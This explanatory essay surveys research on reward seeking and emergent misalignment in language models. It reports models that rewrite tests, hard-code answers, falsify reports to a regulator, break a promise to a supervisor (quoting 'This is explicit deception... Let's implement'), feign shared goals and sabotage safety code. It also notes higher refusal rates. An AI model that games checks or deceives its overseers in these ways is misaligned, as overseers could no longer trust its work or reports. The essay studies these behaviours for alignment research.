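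In a July 2026 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a language model's motive by changing its beliefs about what earns reward. It would be easier to tell the model in its prompt what earns reward, but a capable model might not believe this or might recognize that it was being tested. In one transcript, a model said that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore changed what models believed by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what a grader rewards but never showed an AI model acting on this information, because a model trained on such examples could have copied the behavior without caring about the grader.

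Changing one of a model's beliefs was not enough to show what motivated it. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python code) to ordinary loops. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

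To avoid this problem, the researchers set the grader against another authority and trained two copies of each model:

| | Grader prefers | Users prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Comprehensions | Loops |
| Copy 2 | Loops | Comprehensions |

They then measured the *grader gap*:

rate of comprehensions in copy 1 − rate of comprehensions in copy 2

If the rates were 70% and 40%, for example, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap would be negative for a model that favored users' preferences over the grader's, and about zero for a model that ignored both, even if that model used comprehensions often.

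To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified the authority each model was trained to please. On three other tests, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on average. The researchers think its training was too weak.

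The documents about the grader might also have been more persuasive than the others, which would have made every model look more reward-seeking than it was. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the size of any one gap.

### A promise to a supervisor

The researchers tested four checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers. All four came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve the model's abilities, with no safety training.

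The experiments began with three matters of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents described it as conflicting with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little across checkpoints. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at learning from the documents, which should have affected every pair.

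The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a test that involved a promise, but smaller and less certain on moral dilemmas and longer programming exercises. The researchers don't know why. The models may have cared less about the grader in the tasks with smaller increases, or they may just have recalled the documents less often.

The researchers then tested honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to complete a coding task that required a restricted tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often the copies broke this promise, based on about 300 attempts for each figure.

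| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one.

The late checkpoint often stated its choice explicitly. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, it noted that the leadership objected to broken promises, but it predicted that the grader would check whether the code passed its tests. It then wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement."

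Most of the gap between the two copies came from the one that became far more honest once it believed that honesty earned reward. The other copy broke the promise 87% of the time, but the late checkpoint did so about as often before reading any of the documents, possibly because it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

When the grader was supposed to reward honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one (9% vs. 24%). An honesty test run only under those conditions would have made the late checkpoint look more trustworthy.

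The pattern also appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early checkpoint's behavior but a large effect on the late one's.

### Models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards by editing tests to get coding solutions accepted. The researchers compared each one with the original model on short Python problems where the model chose between comprehensions and loops, and averaged the results over the three authorities they set against the grader.

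| Model | Grader gap in the original | Grader gap after training to reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models were not just repeating the trick they had learned. Training them to cheat seems to have made them give more weight to graders in general. This comparison isolates the cause better than the o3 checkpoints do, because the extra training had a known purpose.

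The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5. Redwood independently had the impression that the training affected this model less deeply. The documents were also about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company.

The researchers ran the document training only once for each copy, so chance could have affected the figures. They repeated one such run five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method, and the results differed by no more than 6 points. But the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation could be larger.

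Several other findings support this. Schoen, one of the study's authors, reports that a model in a toy environment came to favor hints about reward over direct instructions during reinforcement learning. In a similar test, a late o3 checkpoint was asked for an odd number, saw a stray note that the grader rewarded even ones, and gave an even number. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that reinforcement learning can make a policy chase a visible score, such as an account balance, in areas where it had not trained, at the expense of its real task.

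Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of the same thing inside a model. When Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. So at least some of the reward depended on that representation, even though the model did not always mention the grader in its written reasoning.

### Turner's claim after the experiments

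The o3 results are evidence against the expectation that agents trained on reward will rarely act on thoughts about reward. As training went on, the model's beliefs about the grader had more influence on what it did, including whether it kept a promise.

The results are weaker evidence that reward is the model's main goal. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. The promise test doesn't offer that choice, because breaking the promise also finishes the task. The style tests don't offer it either, since a program can work equally well with single or double quotation marks. The model that gave an even number did give up the task for reward, but the researchers picked that transcript as an example.

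The method also can't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward seeking. A model that wanted approval for its own sake and a model that wanted to avoid retraining would both keep the promise if they thought the grader rewarded honesty. A model might also follow the grader without caring about reward, because it considers the grader the best authority on what its task is. To separate some of these possibilities, researchers could teach models that a grader's scores no longer affect training. A model that was only trying to avoid retraining should then stop trying to please the grader.

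The evidence that reward seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Safety training could reduce reward seeking, or it could teach a model what graders reward. Meinke, who supervised the study, goes beyond its results in describing current models as "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Meinke's note also cites an incident in which models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Training had presumably never rewarded them for that, so Meinke infers that they were pursuing a high score. The inference is plausible, but an incident without a comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

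Turner's account of how reward works, which is that it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, holds up better than his prediction that reward would not become a primary goal. In a pretrained language model, some of those thoughts are about graders, so training on reward can strengthen reward seeking without a separate process that turns reward into a goal.

This explanation needs a model that has already learned what graders are and training that strengthens whatever reasoning scores well, but it does not need an analogy with dopamine. If anything, we would expect a different result from learning by prediction errors alone. A model-free agent has to experience a change in reward before it changes its behavior, which is why the care robot ignored a button despite having information that it would bring reward. The late o3 copies learned about the grader from documents while receiving no reward,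 and then behaved differently. In this respect they were more like the rats that pass the devaluation test.

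## How rewarded conduct spreads to an agent's wider character

When Redwood Research trained models to edit tests, the models also began to follow a grader's Python style preferences, even though that training had never rewarded this. This is an example of *generalization of conduct*, in which training on one kind of act changes behavior in situations the training never covered. If the effect extends far enough, a developer who tolerates minor cheating in coding exercises could end up with a model that lies about other things.

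Rewarding one kind of conduct can change a neural network's other behavior, because all its behavior depends on the same parameters. An agent that stores a separate value for every state and action can't generalize this way. Finding out how far such changes spread, and in which direction, requires experiments.

### From bad advice to bank robbery

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after this training, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

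That model learned by imitation, so the examples could have carried a lot of information about the kind of assistant that writes them, while a reward carries much less. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward could have the same effect. They used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in one area, such as health, law, car maintenance or code. They then asked it unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed malice toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

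Rewarding bad answers in one area caused misalignment in others. The effect was much stronger in a version of o3-mini that had received no safety training. In similar experiments where models learned by imitation instead of reward, safety training made little difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behavior matters more in reinforcement learning than in imitation.

In one of the imitation experiments, GPT-4o was trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When later asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. But when Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, though no broad misalignment.

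### Cheating on coding tests

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used prompts or invented documents to tell models about several ways to cheat on coding tasks. One was to end the program early with a code that means "success", so that no test could fail. They then ran reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training, where these tricks worked.

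The models learned to cheat on coding tasks. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, although the reward depended only on those tasks. They pretended to share their developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code meant for safety research. Reading documents about the tricks had not by itself made the models more misaligned.

In attempts to reproduce this with openly available models, the models usually learned to cheat, but only some became clearly more misaligned than comparison models given the same training with the cheats disabled. The effect may depend on the model or on details of its training.

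MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave their models ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks in which the model acted as an agent, so chat tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

### The same act under another description

In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating on the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat and got the reward, but when they tested it without this instruction, it showed 75 to 90% less emergent misalignment. This method is called *inoculation prompting*, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

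A program that scores answers by running tests gives the same reward whether or not the prompt allows cheating. Yet models trained with prompts that allowed cheating and models trained with prompts that didn't differed in how misaligned they became. What a model learned therefore depended on whether cheating broke the rules, as well as on the reward.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to imitate Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction accounted for the Spanish but not the capitals, so the model did not learn to answer in Spanish as a general habit.

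The description can help even if it doesn't make the act innocent. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. A similar-looking prompt with no reference to malice or faulty code did not help. They suggest that the right prompt makes the bad answers less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on it to change in general. The model still learned to write insecure code, perhaps because the prompt accounted for general malice but not for that particular habit.

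Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found further support for this explanation. Prompts that produced more of the unwanted behavior before training were usually better at preventing the model from learning it. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made a model less likely to agree with users' mistakes after training, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made the prompt much less effective.

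Inoculation can also hide a tendency without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions included a similar note about preparing a class.

Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never said they were Hitler. With the training instruction as the system prompt, they nearly always did. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often led them to say they were Hitler.

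Dubiński and colleagues propose that training changes both a general tendency and tendencies tied to particular contexts. Suppose a model's chance of misbehaving is 1/(1 + e^−x), where x = −3 + g + c in coding tasks and x = −3 + g elsewhere. Here g is the general tendency and c is the coding tendency. The numbers below are invented, and the last two columns show the model's behavior without special instructions.

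| Training | g | c | Misbehaves in coding | Misbehaves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Bad code | 3 | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Bad code, with good conduct elsewhere | 0 | 6 | 95% | 5% |
| Bad code, with an instruction that adds 6 to x | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, training raises both tendencies equally, and the general one affects everything else the model does. In the third row, examples of good conduct hold the general tendency down, so the coding tendency alone produces the bad code. In the last row, the instruction already produces the bad code, so training changes little. But the model will still misbehave when it sees that instruction, and perhaps something similar.

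The third row resembles another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, who mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When they told it to put its answers in a Python template, 25% were misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and the problem may be smaller there. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, as a model does in reinforcement learning, the original inoculation prompt triggered misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned from their own answers and reasoned during training, but the 75 to 90% figure comes from tests without the training instruction.

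### Rewarding good conduct

If rewarding bad medical advice can make a model worse in general, rewarding good medical advice might make it better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They described fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model then generated difficult conversations that called for these traits in twelve areas, such as health, law and engineering.

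In one example, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a tour in 50 minutes. This requires updating the robots' firmware while most of them are working. A good answer is to look for a safer workaround, or to update only a few robots at their chargers, with a way to undo the change. Each conversation had its own criteria, which determined the reward.

These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a comparison model with the same amount of computation on standard data alone, then tested both on 53 alignment, safety and health benchmarks that they had not used in training. The model trained on the traits did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 benchmarks, and the decline was significant on three.

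Two further experiments make it less likely that the model improved only because it had practiced similar questions. When the 5% contained only health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 benchmarks outside health. On a test of coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When the researchers instead removed all health and science conversations, the model still improved on health questions.

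They also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. This brought no significant improvement on ten representative benchmarks, while rewarding the traits improved seven. Because the conversations were the same, this is good evidence that the reward mattered.

The researchers tested whether the good conduct would last under pressure by telling the models to act as characters who give bad medical advice or harmful mental health responses. They also tried a helpful medical character. The table shows average scores on five health and mental health benchmarks, where higher is better.

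| Model | No character | Bad medical character | Harmful mental health character | Helpful medical character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.395 | 0.144 | 0.184 | 0.483 |
| Trained on traits | 0.455 | 0.336 | 0.423 | 0.548 |

The harmful characters affected the model trained on the traits much less than they affected the other model, but the helpful character improved both about equally, so the training did not just make the model ignore instructions.

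Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained models to give bad medical advice. The model with trait training still got worse at health questions, but its score on one general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning. This evidence is weaker because any long run of reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to change.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the alignment benchmarks, the model trained on the traits refused 23.9% of requests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the researchers looked only at questions both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 benchmarks.

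The model might also have learned what graders like. Sixteen of the benchmarks used material from real conversations, which should look less like tests. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average. This suggests a real but smaller improvement in ordinary use, though it doesn't rule out reward seeking.

### Shortcuts learned from reward and from examples

A model can learn a shortcut by discovering that it earns reward or by copying another model that uses it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) compares the two. The researchers built four "vulnerability games", each with a loophole that the instructions did not mention. Models could earn more reward by behaving safely only in test-like situations, copying text to raise an automatic score, changing an exposed score field, or overstating their confidence in their answers.

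The models often found the loopholes. In some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer watching only that performance would not have noticed. Some shortcuts carried over to other tasks, but only to a limited extent. Models also picked up shortcuts by imitating a model that had learned them from reward. In several cases, shortcuts learned through reinforcement were harder to remove than those learned by imitation.

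One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens a model's own way of reaching the shortcut, while imitation may teach only what the result looks like. Another is that reinforcement initially produced a stronger habit. A fair test would give the same corrective training to two models that start out using the shortcut equally often.

Imitation can also prepare a model to learn a shortcut from reward. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle written as a small program. For example, a model might have to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7, which it could do with 3 × 5 + 7. It could also cheat by changing the target number or rewriting the test so that every answer passed.

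With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated without being asked in 1.2% of them. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat before, now cheated on 96% of puzzles by the end of reinforcement learning, while Llama 3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

The examples also influenced how the models cheated. After imitation and reinforcement, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test. A smaller model that had discovered cheating through reward alone changed the target number instead.

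The habit then spread to ordinary programming problems. An AI judge classified about 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests as cheats before any of this training, and 38% afterwards. The model had practiced rewriting a test file, but on these problems it usually cheated by writing the expected answers into its code, so it had probably learned something more general. In another model, Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after imitation and 17% after reinforcement learning.

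Removing the cheating examples before training kept Qwen2.5-7B's cheating close to zero throughout reinforcement learning. Telling the model to cheat during reinforcement learning also reduced cheating afterwards, but the model's ability to solve the puzzles honestly dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Penalizing cheating preserved that ability better.

### New motives or familiar characters

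One explanation for these results is that reinforcement builds new motives. A model repeatedly rewarded for deception on a test might develop a general drive to deceive. Another explanation is that the model has already learned many characters from human writing, and training selects among them.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defends a version of the second explanation. On this view, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. When the network learns to give a certain answer, it becomes more likely to portray the Assistant as a character who would give that answer.

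Suppose a model initially assigns a 95% probability to the Assistant being honest and 5% to it being malicious. An honest assistant would slip a security flaw into a program 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a single flawed program raises the probability of malice from 5% to 72%. But if the user asked for a flawed program and both kinds of assistant would supply it 90% of the time, the probability stays at 5%. This would explain why describing an act differently can change what the model learns from it.

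There is some evidence from inside models that training selects a persona the model already has. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, while suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. After their reinforcement learning experiments, characters such as a "bad boy persona" also appeared in some models' reasoning. On their tests, training on a few hundred good examples reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code, which would be surprising if the earlier training had built an entirely new set of motives.

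This evidence can't rule out new motives, however. Wang and colleagues looked for features with a tool they had trained on the model's pretraining data, so it was likely to miss anything that arose only during later training. The gridworld agents also developed habits such as disabling an off switch without any training on human text, so reinforcement can produce a disposition even in an agent that has learned no characters from text.

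Reward seeking is another difficult case because it grew stronger during o3's reinforcement learning and is not an obvious trait of the helpful Assistant that developers want. One commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* guesses that motives centered on reward now overpower differences in character training across all models. But text about AI contains plenty of reward-seeking machines that a model could imitate. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behavior their account explains.

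Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by changing the text a model is trained on before it receives any reward. They could train one network on stories in which people who cheat on tests are also cruel, and another on stories in which cheaters are kind, then reward both for the same cheating. If reward selects a character the network has already learned, the first network should become crueler than the second. If the cheating itself builds a general motive, the two networks should differ less.

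A smaller experiment by Tan and colleagues already points toward selection. They taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capital letters. Adding "You are Alice" to later training prompts could then keep the model from learning capitals as a general habit, but this didn't work on a model that hadn't been taught about Alice. Associations a model has already learned can therefore affect how far new training spreads, at least for a habit as simple as writing in capitals.

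Another test is to ask a trained model to play many characters. A motive that is part of the Assistant character should weaken when the model plays someone else. If the model keeps trying to please a grader as a pirate, a nurse and a chess teacher, the motive probably doesn't depend on any one character.

Both explanations can be true. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that pretraining may supply a character, a little further training may bring it out, and reinforcement may then entrench it. In that case, a tendency that began as imitation could become hard to remove.

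### Moral habit in people

Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts. The experiments with language models look similar in some ways, since practicing one kind of conduct changes other kinds. How an act is described probably matters for people too. Suppose two trainee car sellers practice hiding faults from buyers. One knows that the buyers are actors in a fraud-detection course, while the other is doing it for commission. Most people would worry more about the second trainee's honesty outside work.

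But the causes may be quite different in a person and a language model. The second trainee might get used to lying, start to make excuses for it, or spend time with colleagues who admire it. A language model has no such colleagues, and it has read about thousands of liars before it receives its first reward. The models trained on Hitler's biography also changed character completely because of a few words in an instruction, which doesn't usually happen to a person.

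Moral learning in people can also be limited. The dilemmas in Maier and colleagues' study changed people's donations but not their aversion to acts that only look harmful. For a closer comparison, researchers could have people and models play the same game, reward both for breaking its rules, and tell half of each group that breaking the rules is part of the game. They could then test the honesty of both groups in an unrelated task. If the description made a similar difference in both, that would show a shared pattern of behavior, though people and models could have reached it in different ways.
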